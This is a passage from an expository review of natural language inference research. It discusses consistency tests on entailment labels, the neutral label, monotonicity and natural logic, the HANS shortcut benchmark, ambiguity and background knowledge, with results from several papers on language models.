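| $a$ contradicts $b$ | $(b, a)$ | anything except entailment (possible-premise) | 99.6% |
| $a$ is neutral to $b$ | $(b, a)$ | anything except contradiction (strict) | 91.3% |

The high scores in the top two rows are less impressive than they look, because a model could do well on these chains by using $c$ alone. In both rows, $c$ is the hypothesis of a source pair and also of the new pair, and Blanck and colleagues noticed that the model tends to repeat a hypothesis's earlier label. For example, when $b$ was neutral to $a$ and contradicted $c$, the model labelled 87.1% of the $(a, c)$ pairs contradictions, although the rule only excludes entailment. Reversal removes this advantage because the caption becomes the hypothesis, a role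 captions never had in training.

There were 3,023 reversed contradictions. Blanck and colleagues take the difference between 79.5% and 99.6%, and similar results for other rules, as evidence that the model's notion of inference is closer to the possible-premise reading. They add that the data do not yet fully separate the two readings.

Even this cautious conclusion seems too strong. The model labelled 79.5% of the reversals as contradiction, 20.1% as neutral and 0.4% as entailment. Only contradiction is correct under the symmetry rule, so the model scores 79.5%. The "not entailment" rule also accepts neutral, so its score is 99.6% and could not have been lower than the symmetry score. A model that answered "neutral" to every reversed pair would score 100% under the "not entailment" rule and zero under the symmetry rule.

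The definitions raise a more serious problem. The two readings differ only when the premise is impossible, and the premise of a reversed pair is the original hypothesis. Blanck and colleagues count a neutral answer to a reversed contradiction as correct on the possible-premise reading, but it is correct only if the original hypothesis describes something impossible. Few SNLI hypotheses do, because a caption that is false of one photo can be true of another. Pets can sit on a couch, for example. For such hypotheses, both readings make the reversed pair a contradiction, so neither explains why a fifth of the answers were neutral.

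A better explanation comes from Blanck and colleagues' inspection of 100 reversals, 50 that the model had labelled contradiction again and 50 that it had labelled neutral. In 25 of the neutral ones, the new premise began with something like "The man" and the new hypothesis with "A man". Suppose the caption is "A man is running" and the hypothesis is "The man is asleep". In that order, "the man" is the runner, but in the reverse order "a man" could be somebody else, so neutral is a reasonable answer. Only 8 of the 50 reversals labelled contradiction had this feature. Another 7 of the neutral group were arguably neutral in both directions, so their original contradiction labels were doubtful.

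If these samples are representative, leaving out the pairs with mismatched articles would raise the share of symmetric answers from 79.5% to roughly 87%. This share also depends on the training data. When Blanck and colleagues used pairs generated by Llama 3.3 instead of DeepSeek-R1, the model labelled 87.3% of the reversed contradictions as contradictions.

An experiment to distinguish the two readings would need impossible premises, and SNLI has hardly any. Ordinary readers might not agree with either definition. If asked whether "The dog is asleep and is not asleep" entails "The dog is asleep", many would probably say yes because the hypothesis repeats part of the premise. That answer is not allowed under the possible-premise reading, and the strict reading allows it only if the pair is also labelled "contradiction".

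### Splitting a hypothesis into claims

Other rules link a hypothesis to its parts. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, used a language model to split the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI test pairs into atoms, short statements that each carry a single piece of information. One premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand". This splits into six atoms. By Srikanth and Rudinger's labels, the premise entails four of them, including that there are two people and that people are cutting grass. It contradicts the other two, that the people are men and that the cutting is by hand. (One might question the grass. The pair are dressed in American colors and could be in a parade.)

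The label for the whole hypothesis should then fit the labels for its atoms. If the premise entails the hypothesis, it must entail every atom. If it contradicts the hypothesis, it must contradict at least one atom. If the pair is neutral, at least one atom must be neutral and none may contradict the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger had six language models label each whole pair, identify the atoms that the hypothesis entailed, and label those atoms against the premise. They counted a model as consistent on a pair if its own answers obeyed these rules.

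| Model | Accuracy on whole pairs | Consistent | Consistent when the whole label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 84.0% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 84.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 81.2% | 41.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1% | 74.4% | 46.9% |

The most accurate of the six models was not the most consistent. All six were far less consistent on pairs they mislabeled, so an inconsistency is a useful warning that a label may be wrong, even where no gold label exists. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest.

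Srikanth and Rudinger examined 50 of GPT-4o's inconsistencies and found that some came from the stilted wording of the atoms rather than from a failure to reason about the scene. In one pair, the premise describes a man cycling down a paved trail, and the hypothesis is "The man is riding on the sidewalk." GPT-4o labelled the pair neutral, which is reasonable. But it failed to label the atom "The thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk" as entailed by the hypothesis, so that atom dropped out of the test. The premise entailed all the remaining atoms, which made the neutral label look inconsistent.

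The rule for contradiction is also too strong. The premise "Exactly one of Anna and Ben is asleep" contradicts the hypothesis "Anna and Ben are asleep," but it is neutral towards "Anna is asleep" and towards "Ben is asleep." A model that labelled all three pairs correctly would be inconsistent under the rule. The rule therefore does not hold on either modal reading, though such cases are probably rare among photo captions.

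Deriving a hypothesis's label from the labels of its atoms is risky for another reason. If entailment only requires the hypothesis to be very probable, a premise can entail every atom without entailing the whole hypothesis. Ten independent claims that are each 95% likely have only about a 60% chance of all being true. When Srikanth and Rudinger computed each pair's label from a model's labels for its atoms, all six models were less accurate than when asked about the whole hypothesis. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 81.9%.

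The number of atoms in a hypothesis depends on how finely it is split. Srikanth and Rudinger's method produced more than three atoms per hypothesis. Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, used a different splitter, which found only one atom in 8,767 of the 9,824 SNLI test hypotheses (89.2%). Four fine-tuned encoders lost between 0.61 and 0.79 percentage points of accuracy when Huang labelled the atoms separately and combined the results by strict rules. Only 1,057 hypotheses had more than one atom, so if they account for the whole loss, accuracy on them fell by six or seven points. Under the strict rules, one mistaken "contradiction" on one atom makes the whole pair a contradiction, and Huang found that the rules produced too many contradictions.

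Huang's remedy was to add up the probabilities the model gives each label across the atoms and choose the label with the highest total. With this method, training a small encoder on atoms instead of whole sentences raised its accuracy on the 149 three-atom hypotheses from 76.5% to 86.6%. Its accuracy on the 25 four-atom hypotheses fell from 88% to 72%, though that sample is too small to show much. Adding probabilities is a poor substitute for the logical rules. If a model confidently gave the right label to each of the six lawn-mower atoms, four would be labelled entailment and two contradiction, so the method would choose entailment, even though the hypothesis wrongly describes the father and daughter as two men cutting grass by hand.

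### Symmetry and self-entailment in mathematical sentences

Mathematical prose ought to be easier to test, because mathematicians try to write precisely. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) took 31 sentences from the abstracts of a journal on category theory, a branch of abstract algebra. Three team members each wrote an entailed, a contradictory and a neutral hypothesis for every sentence, for 279 pairs in total. They tried to avoid pronouns and phrases with "this" or "that" when the referent was unclear, a problem related to the one that affected the SNLI reversals.

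Even so, the language models that de Paiva and colleagues tested did not always treat contradiction as symmetric. In 49 of 495 cases, a model that had labelled a pair a contradiction gave the reversed pair a different label. (The paper describes the total as five times 93, which is 465, but the share is about a tenth either way.) This suggests that mismatched articles are not the only cause of asymmetry. They also cite earlier work on SICK, whose human annotators produced asymmetric contradictions without realising it, and they consider the models' record better.

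They also gave models the same sentence as premise and hypothesis. One model failed on one of 180 such pairs, and in a larger run the error occurred in 3 of 2,312. The sentence in the first failure was "We do not include any guiding examples." The model correctly noted that the two statements were identical, then concluded that there was "no logical inference or contradiction between them" and chose neutral. Under the possible-premise reading, a sentence is neutral to itself only if it is impossible, and leaving out examples is possible. The model may have assumed that an inference has to add something new. An error rate of about one in 800 hardly affects a benchmark score, but the first failure shows that a model can describe the relation between two sentences correctly and still choose the wrong label.

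Newer models still have consistency problems. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 sets of five questions for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. Each set has a basic question and four rewordings, such as a double negation. The model can answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". In April 2026, GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly but got all five right in only 86.6% of the sets. Some of this drop is expected because a single error spoils a set. If errors were independent and equally likely on every version, the model would get about 94.6% of the sets fully right. The rest of the gap comes mainly from harder wordings. On questions with nested negations, GPT-5.4 got only half of the sets fully right.

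When Gu and Chen raised the model's reasoning effort to high, its score on nested negation rose from 50% to 94%, but its score on sets about quantifiers such as "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. The overall score stayed at 86.6%. On 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, the model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" when the inference was valid.

### What the neutral label contains

Neutral, also called "cannot be determined", is the hardest label to interpret. Entailment and contradiction each stand for one relation between two sentences. Neutral covers every pair where neither relation holds, which can happen in many ways. Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026), in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, distinguish pairs on unrelated topics, pairs whose hypothesis is more specific than the premise, and pairs where some feature of language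 use blocks an inference that would otherwise hold.

To check their data, De Paiva and colleagues created unrelated pairs by replacing every premise with "Right adjoints preserve limits" and keeping the 279 hypotheses, such as one about whether a paper includes examples. The four models they tested labelled at least 96% of these pairs neutral. A model can label such pairs correctly by doing little more than detecting that the two sentences are about different topics.

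A hypothesis can overlap with its premise but be more specific. One SNLI premise describes two young men climbing a tree, and the hypothesis is "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee." The premise entails that people are climbing a tree but leaves open whether they are brothers and why they are climbing. Torres-Moreno and colleagues explain such pairs in terms of sets. All pairs of brothers are pairs of people, so one can infer people from brothers but not the reverse.

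Blocked inferences are more demanding. One of de Paiva and colleagues' pairs has the premise "In the nilpotent case, this nerve is known to be a Kan complex" and the hypothesis "This nerve is not known to be a Kan complex." The sentences would contradict each other without the opening phrase, but that phrase limits the premise to a special case, and the general case may still be unknown. A reader can see this without knowing the technical terms. Here the premise's wording, rather than language use, blocks the inference, but the effect is the same. Models failed to account for the phrase and labeled the pair a contradiction. In another pair, the premise reports a proof that magnetic monopoles form an abelian group, and the hypothesis drops the word "magnetic". The mathematicians chose neutral because the premise covers only magnetic monopoles, but none of the five models in the first round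 chose that label.

Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, divide neutral pairs in another way, into true and conflicting neutrals. The annotator finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction in a true neutral, but strong reasons for both in a conflicting one. Their example is an SNLI pair about two people embracing, where the label depends on which way they face. In an ordinary hug they face opposite directions, but if one hugs the other from behind, they face the same way. SNLI gave this pair no gold label because the annotators disagreed too much, but Nighojkar and colleagues would call it neutral.

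The neutral label can even include replies that contain no judgement. De Paiva and colleagues used a keyword-searching script to extract labels from the models' replies. If the script found none of the three labels, which could happen when a reply didn't follow the instructions, they counted the reply as neutral, on the usual principle that neutral means neither entailment nor contradiction.

The modal definitions set a stricter standard for the neutral label, because the premise must be able to be true both in a situation where the hypothesis is true and in one where the hypothesis is false. A model that understood why the tree-climbing pair is neutral could describe both situations, perhaps two brothers retrieving a Frisbee and two friends enjoying the view. The usual NLI test doesn't require such descriptions, so a model can also answer "neutral" because it failed to prove entailment or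 contradiction.

On de Paiva and colleagues' pairs, most models were least accurate on the neutral label. Llama 3 got 96.8% of the contradictions and 94.6% of the entailments right but only 48.4% of the neutral pairs, and it labelled over a third of the neutral pairs as contradictions. In a sample of 89 pairs that GPT-4 had written, it later labelled 41.4% of the pairs it had intended as neutral as entailments. Some of these may have been badly written, since the mathematicians accepted only 83% of GPT-4's intended labels in that sample. Both models are now old, and they chose neutral too rarely, whereas GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" too often. A single accuracy figure for the neutral class would hide this difference, and it would also count a correct answer on the pairs about right adjoints the same as one on the pair about the nilpotent case.

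## How sentence structure decides the label

"The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, even though it contains the same words as the first sentence. Linguists call two examples that differ in only one respect a minimal pair. Such pairs can show whether a system uses a sentence's grammar or only its vocabulary.

| What differs | Entails the hypothesis | Does not entail it | Hypothesis |
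|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the subject of the passive | The judge was paid by the actor | The actor was paid by the judge | The actor paid the judge |
| "Some" or "no" | Some parrots talk | No parrots talk | Some birds talk |
| "Because" or "if" | Because the banker ran, the doctors left | If the banker ran, the doctors left | The banker ran |
| Who is inside the relative clause | The senator that admired the secretary saw the actor | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor | The senator saw the actor |
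| "Knew" or "believed" | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted | The lawyer believed that the judges shouted | The judges shouted |

Most of these sentences are close to ones that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen used in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They point out that it is often unclear whether a pair that isn't an entailment should be labeled neutral or contradiction. For example, if the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" is strictly neutral, because the two may have helped each other. But people will probably assume that the help went one way, so an annotator using a looser standard could choose contradiction.

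### Managed, forgot, knew and believed

Some verbs settle whether the event mentioned after them happened. With an implicative verb, such as "manage to" or "forget to", this can depend on whether the sentence is negated. With a factive verb, such as "know that" or "admit that", the clause is assumed to be true either way. MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, use a 2006 classification by Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen, which sorts these verbs by what follows from the plain sentence and from its negation.

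| Sentence | If it is true | If its negation is true |
|---|---|---|
| He managed to escape | He escaped | He did not escape |
| He was forced to sell | He sold | Open |
| He was permitted to live | Open | He did not live |
| He forgot to pay | He did not pay | He paid |
| He refused to fight | He did not fight | Open |
| He hesitated to ask | Open | He asked |
| He admitted that he knew | He knew | He knew |
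| He pretended he was sick | He was not sick | He was not sick |
| He wanted to fly | Open | Open |

Saying that someone knows or admits something implies that it is true, but saying that they believe or want it does not. In one FraCaS problem, Smith believed that a company had won a contract, and the official answer to whether the company had won it is "Don't know".

The label can depend on the grammar that follows a verb as well as on the verb itself. "Jim forgot to pay" entails that Jim did not pay, but "Jim forgot that dancing is fun" entails that dancing is fun.

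The rule for "permitted" is less reliable than some others in the table because it describes what a reader would usually infer. MacCartney and Manning conclude that "We were not permitted to smoke" contradicts "We smoked Cuban cigars", but people do smoke where they are not permitted to, so the pair is strictly neutral.

### Upward and downward positions

"Some parrots talk" entails "Some birds talk" because, after "some", a more general word can replace a more specific one. After "no", the replacement works only in the other direction, so "No fish talk" entails "No carp talk". This property is called monotonicity. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) uses the standard definition, in which a position is upward monotone if a term there can be replaced with a more general one without making a true sentence false, and downward monotone if it can be replaced with a more specific one.

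Each quantifier has two positions. In "Every bird sings", "bird" is in the first and "sings" in the second.

| Quantifier | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| some | upward | upward |
| no | downward | downward |
| every | downward | upward |
| not every | upward | downward |
| most | neither | upward |

In an example from MacCartney and Manning's *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference* (2008), "Every firm saw costs grow more than expected" entails "Every large firm saw costs grow". The hypothesis makes the subject more specific by adding "large" and the predicate more general by dropping "more than expected". "Every" allows both changes, but if "some" or "most" replaces it in both sentences, the inference fails. The two sentences still share as many words, so a system that measures only word overlap would not detect the difference.

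When one downward position sits inside another, the two reversals cancel out, and replacing a specific word with a more general one gives an entailment, as in an ordinary upward position. "Nobody" and "without" each create a downward position, so "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes".

Downward positions are more common than these examples suggest. "If an animal barks, the baby wakes" entails "If a dog barks, the baby wakes", because the "if" clause is downward monotone. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026), which examines monotonicity and agreement among annotators, quotes MacCartney's remark that constructions that are not upward monotone are "surprisingly widespread", and says that linguists still dispute how to classify words such as "only" and "many". Even an expert has to choose between theories to label a pair that depends on one of those words.

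### Natural logic: from premise to hypothesis by edits

One way to handle such inferences is to translate both sentences into first-order logic and search for a proof. MacCartney and Manning report that an earlier system built this way found proofs for under 4% of the test problems in the first RTE challenge. Everyday sentences are difficult to translate because of idioms, vagueness, ellipsis and many other features. Natural logic, which dates back to Aristotle's syllogisms, applies its rules directly to the sentences.

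MacCartney and Manning's version turns the premise into the hypothesis through a series of small edits and tracks how each one changes the meaning. It uses seven relations derived from set theory. Two sets divide everything into four regions: what is in both, what is only in the first, what is only in the second and what is in neither. Each region can be empty or not, which gives 16 combinations. In nine of them, at least one set contains nothing or everything. The other seven are the basic relations, which apply to both words and whole sentences.

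| Relation | Example | For two sentences | NLI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | True in the same situations | entailment |
| Forward entailment | crow, bird | The first guarantees the second, but not the reverse | entailment |
| Reverse entailment | European, French | The second guarantees the first, but not the reverse | neutral |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | Exactly one is true | contradiction |
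| Alternation | cat, dog | Not both true, possibly neither | contradiction |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | At least one is true, possibly both | neutral |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | None of the above | neutral |

Leaving out the nine combinations means assuming that every sentence is true in some situations and false in others. The method therefore doesn't require a choice between the strict and possible-premise readings of the labels.

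An edit deletes, inserts or replaces some words. Deleting a modifier normally gives forward entailment, since every red car is a car, and inserting one gives reverse entailment. Replacing a word gives whatever relation holds between the old word and the new one. Inserting or deleting "not", however, gives negation. Deleting "former" gives alternation, because a former student is not a student. Deleting "alleged" gives independence, because an alleged spy may or may not be a spy.

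The context can then change the relation. "Not" swaps forward and reverse entailment, as any downward position does. It also swaps alternation and cover. Nothing is both French and German, so everything is either not French or not German. Other contexts remove the relation. "Early" and "late" exclude each other, and so do "Everyone was early" and "Everyone was late", but "Someone was early" and "Someone was late" can both be true.

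Finally, the method joins the relations from successive edits. Two forward entailments make a forward entailment, and two negations make an equivalence. An alternation followed by a negation also makes a forward entailment. For example, fish and humans exclude each other, and "nonhuman" covers everything that is not human, so every fish is nonhuman.

MacCartney and Manning show that "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle" in three edits.

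| Sentence | Edit | Relation between the words | Relation to the previous sentence | Relation to the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimpy is a cat | | | | |
| Stimpy is a dog | replace "cat" with "dog" | alternation | alternation | alternation |
| Stimpy is not a dog | insert "not" | negation | negation | forward entailment |
| Stimpy is not a poodle | replace "dog" with "poodle" | reverse entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment |

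The first edit produces a sentence that is false if the premise is true. This does not break the method, which records the conflict as alternation. Inserting "not" turns the alternation into forward entailment, by the same rule that lets "fish" entail "nonhuman". The last edit replaces "dog" with a more specific word, which would give reverse entailment without the "not" but gives forward entailment under it. Two forward entailments combine into a forward entailment, so the label is entailment.

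### Where natural logic loses information

Joining relations doesn't always give a definite result. For example, "Stimpy is a cat" excludes "Stimpy is a dog", which excludes both "Stimpy is a Siamese cat" and "Stimpy is a parrot". The chain of relations is the same for both, but only the first is compatible with the premise. Of the 49 ways to join two basic relations, 17 leave more than one possible relation. MacCartney and Manning's program, NatLog, treats all 17 as independence, which leads to the label neutral. If the relations are picked at random, all information about how the first and last sentences are related is lost after about five joins on average.

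NatLog can therefore output "neutral" even when the premise entails or contradicts the hypothesis, because information is lost over the series of edits. A different series might have given the right label. The method also has no general way to combine several premises, and it can't derive some simple equivalences, such as the one between "Not every bird flies" and "Some bird does not fly".

Factive verbs cause a more specific error. "He admitted that he knew" entails "He knew", so deleting "admitted that" gives forward entailment. Under "not", the rules would reverse the entailment and label the pair "He didn't admit that he knew" and "He didn't know" neutral. The right label is contradiction, because the first sentence still presupposes that he knew. MacCartney and Manning recognised the problem and left it for later work.

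NatLog answered 70% of 183 FraCaS problems correctly, compared with 56% for always giving the most common answer and 60% for its developers' previous system. The test left out problems with several premises or no clear answer. When NatLog answered "Yes", it was right 89% of the time, but it found only 66% of the problems whose answer was "Yes". It got 43 of 44 quantifier problems right. On ellipsis, which the method does not model, its accuracy was 24%.

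These results are good for a system that can show how it reached each answer, but people had corrected NatLog's alignments between words in the premise and words in the hypothesis. On the third RTE challenge, where premises were longer and inferences more varied, NatLog alone reached only 59% accuracy on a two-way choice. Adding it to Stanford's existing RTE system raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

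### HANS: a test for three shortcuts

The neural networks that later became standard for NLI had no such rules built in and had to learn from training pairs how structure affects the label. By 2019, BERT, a fine-tuned encoder, had reached 84% accuracy on MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues suspected that such models were partly relying on shortcuts, and built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out. It targets three heuristics, or rules of thumb, based on comparing the hypothesis with the premise. It does not cover the separate problem of clues in the hypothesis alone.

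| Heuristic | What it assumes the premise entails | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from the premise's words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor", so "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken stretch of the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer", so "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced", so "The lawyer danced" |
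| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran", so "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", so "The actor slept" |

Training on MultiNLI encourages a model to adopt these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in its training set that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261 pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could keep the heuristic and add an exception for negation.

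HANS has 30 templates, ten for each heuristic. The heuristic gives the right answer in five of the ten and the wrong answer in the other five. A program filled each template with different words to make 1,000 pairs, for 30,000 in total. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that fit together in either order, because a model could correctly label a pair like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" just from the fact that books can't read. Where a template depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment, so a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as non-entailment.

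BERT and three older networks, all trained on MultiNLI, nearly always answered "entailment". BERT scored between 95% and 99% on examples where that was the correct label, depending on the heuristic. On the other examples, where guessing would give 50%, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. Its scores also varied widely between sentence structures.

| Premise | Hypothesis, not entailed | BERT's accuracy |
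|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0% |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0% |
| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor | The senator saw the actor | 1% |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author | The athletes saw the author | 1% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors | The artists saw the authors | 8% |
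| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker | The lawyer saw the banker | 22% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | 39% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor | The senators ran | 50% |

The top row shows the same kind of error as the man-bites-dog example from 2015. Yet BERT can tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it did well at matching verbs to their subjects. They think BERT had the grammatical information, but training on MultiNLI did too little to make it use that information for inference.

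Some HANS sentences are hard for people too. Many readers have to reread "The senators paid in the office danced", which means that the senators who were paid in the office danced. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76% accuracy, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded over half of them for failing easy control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so their mistakes don't suggest that they were using the shortcuts.

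When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs similar to those in HANS to the training data, BERT's scores on HANS rose to about 100% and its MultiNLI score hardly changed. Part of the improvement came from learning the templates. In another experiment, they left out the passive pairs whose correct label was entailment but kept the non-entailment ones, and BERT then scored 0% on the pairs they had left out. It had apparently learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

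### Structural tests since HANS

Ordinary training on MultiNLI still produces the same failure. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the non-entailed pairs for the three heuristics. The training method that did best without harming accuracy on entailed pairs raised these scores to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%, but the last two are still below chance.

Large language models do better on HANS with prompting alone than BERT does after training on MultiNLI. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI without any examples in the prompt, while the BERT model they trained on MultiNLI scored 52% on HANS. GPT-4o's HANS score is above the Mechanical Turk workers' average but well below the linguists'. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and HANS has been public since 2019, so newer models may do better partly because they have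 seen similar items.

Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a parser-made graph of each sentence's meaning. Accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MultiNLI. The graphs exaggerated small differences between the sentences, which made the model answer "non-entailment" more often. This helps on HANS, where the sentences in the difficult pairs look alike but the first does not entail the second. A higher HANS score can therefore come from answering "entailment" less often in general rather than from handling grammar better.

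Training on MultiNLI may bring the shortcuts back even in larger models. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA model and a Qwen model fine-tuned on a small part of MultiNLI got 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right. Training that also used a general description of the task raised these figures to 47.5% and 50.3%. The models had little training data, though, so they may have scored poorly for reasons other than the shortcuts.

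Gu and Chen's consistency test evaluates newer models on other changes in structure, such as replacing "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original question and the contrapositive version correctly in 72.4% of cases. With high reasoning effort, this rose to 94.5%, and the full GPT-5.4 reached 93.8% without high reasoning effort. Every model scored at least 94% on the passive rewordings. These scores may not mean that newer models have solved the problem BERT had, because one of the rewordings only changes "Is the ground wet?" to "Is the ground made wet?", which doesn't require working out who did what to whom.

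Syllogisms are closer to the older work on quantifiers. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested whether models could judge an argument by its form, regardless of whether the conclusion was believable. Six models scored above 95%, including Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6%, while five scored below 70%. Weaker models now account for most failures on this kind of structure.

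A correct label still doesn't show how a model represents the sentence. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared the internal representations of sentences in four language models. People judge two sentences to be similar when the same person does the same thing to the same person. In the models, overall similarity depended less on this and more on syntax. However, some attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, reliably registered who did what to whom.

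### When one sentence has two structures

The rules so far assume that a sentence has one structure, but "I saw the man with the telescope" has two. If "with the telescope" modifies "the man", the sentence entails "The man had a telescope". If it modifies "saw", I looked through the telescope, and the hypothesis is neutral. A reader who understands every word and reasons correctly could therefore choose either label.

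Negation can also give a sentence two readings that take different labels. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) pairs the premise that a novel has been banned in many schools with the hypothesis "The novel has not been banned in many schools." The pair is neutral if the hypothesis means that many schools have not banned the novel, but a contradiction if it means that not many schools have banned it. Of nine crowdworkers, four chose neutral and five chose contradiction. When Liu and colleagues spelled out either meaning, all nine agreed on its label.

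That pair comes from AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 pairs that allows more than one correct label. About 35% of the pairs are ambiguous, and each of these includes a rewritten sentence for every reading. Liu and colleagues wrote or collected 142 pairs themselves. A language model generated the rest, two linguistics students annotated each one, and one of the researchers combined their answers. In a sample of ambiguous pairs, syntax caused the ambiguity in only 8.6%, and the scope of words like "not" and "many" caused it in another 7.6%. Pragmatic ambiguity, such as whether "I'm afraid" expresses worry or regret, was the largest group at 44.8%.

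When asked, as usual, to choose one label, crowdworkers hardly agreed on the ambiguous pairs (Fleiss's kappa was 0.12), but they agreed much more on the rewritten versions (0.67). They accepted 96.7% of the true readings as possible meanings, but they also accepted 46.7% of the distractors, which were slightly garbled paraphrases, so they were probably fairly generous judges.

The language models of 2023 did badly. Given four solved examples, GPT-4 produced a set of readings and labels that the crowdworkers judged correct for 32% of the ambiguous pairs in a sample of 50. The linguists' readings passed the same kind of check 89.7% of the time. For 76% of the pairs of readings, GPT-4 gave contradictory answers, answering both that a sentence could have either meaning and that each was the only possible meaning. The best fine-tuned encoder predicted the exact set of labels for 43.6% of AmbiEnt's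 pairs, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

Later models also tend to settle on one reading without mentioning the other. *Correct-Detect* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B could identify ambiguous premises in part of AmbiEnt. They detected between 0% and 21% of the ambiguous cases, depending on the model and prompt.

Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, looked for signs that smaller models represent ambiguity internally. They started with "The man saw the woman with the telescope" and changed the last noun. "Binoculars" keeps both readings, while "dress" leaves only one that makes sense. Four models with around 7 billion parameters got between 36% and 53% of the syntactic items right, and the one with the highest score had answered "yes" to almost everything. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal representations separated ambiguous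 from unambiguous sentences with over 90% accuracy. Karamolegkou and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about ambiguity that they fail to use in their answers. This may give the models too much credit, because the classifier saw only variants of this one sentence and could have succeeded by recognising nouns for things one can see through.

More reasoning has helped only a little. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 covered every reading of an ambiguous request in 8.4% of cases with low reasoning effort and 16.0% with high effort. The requests came from Ambrosia, a benchmark without entailment labels. A model that gives only the most natural reading would fail this test but could still do well on SNLI or MultiNLI, where each pair has one gold label and most annotators probably picked the same reading.

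## World knowledge and implied meaning

Two readers can agree on a premise's structure and the meaning of every word in it, yet choose different labels because one knows a fact the other doesn't. Suppose the premise describes a 68-year-old woman with diabetes who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Her eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 25. The hypothesis is "She is taking a drug that she should avoid."

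| What the reader knows | Label |
|---|---|
| Nothing about eGFR or metformin | neutral |
| An eGFR below 30 means severe kidney impairment | neutral |
| The same, and also that people with severe kidney impairment should not take metformin | entailment |

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, use this patient, with a different hypothesis, in a test of clinical inference. If $P$ is the premise, $H$ the hypothesis and $K$ the reader's background knowledge, the last row of the table meets three conditions:

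$$P \not\models H \qquad K \not\models H \qquad P \land K \models H$$

Here $\models$ stands for strict entailment. Neither the premise nor the background knowledge entails the hypothesis alone, but together they do. The middle condition is needed because adding a premise never removes a conclusion in classical logic, so if $K$ entailed $H$ by itself, $K$ together with any sentence would entail $H$ too. Without the condition, "Two dogs are running through a field" would entail "Paris is the capital of France" for a reader who knows some geography. The medical facts in the table meet the condition because none of them is about this particular woman.

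Background knowledge comes in several kinds, and a wrong label means something different for each.

| Kind of knowledge | Premise | Hypothesis | What the reader adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | A dog is jumping with a ball in its mouth | An animal has a ball | Dogs are animals |
| General fact | Anna lives in Stockholm | Anna lives in Europe | Stockholm is in Europe |
| Specialist fact | A woman with an eGFR of 25 takes metformin | She is taking a drug that she should avoid | The two medical facts above |
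| Expectation about events | Alex curses himself for forgetting his bag and tells the cashier he needs to buy one | The shop does not provide free bags | People rarely pay for what they can get free |

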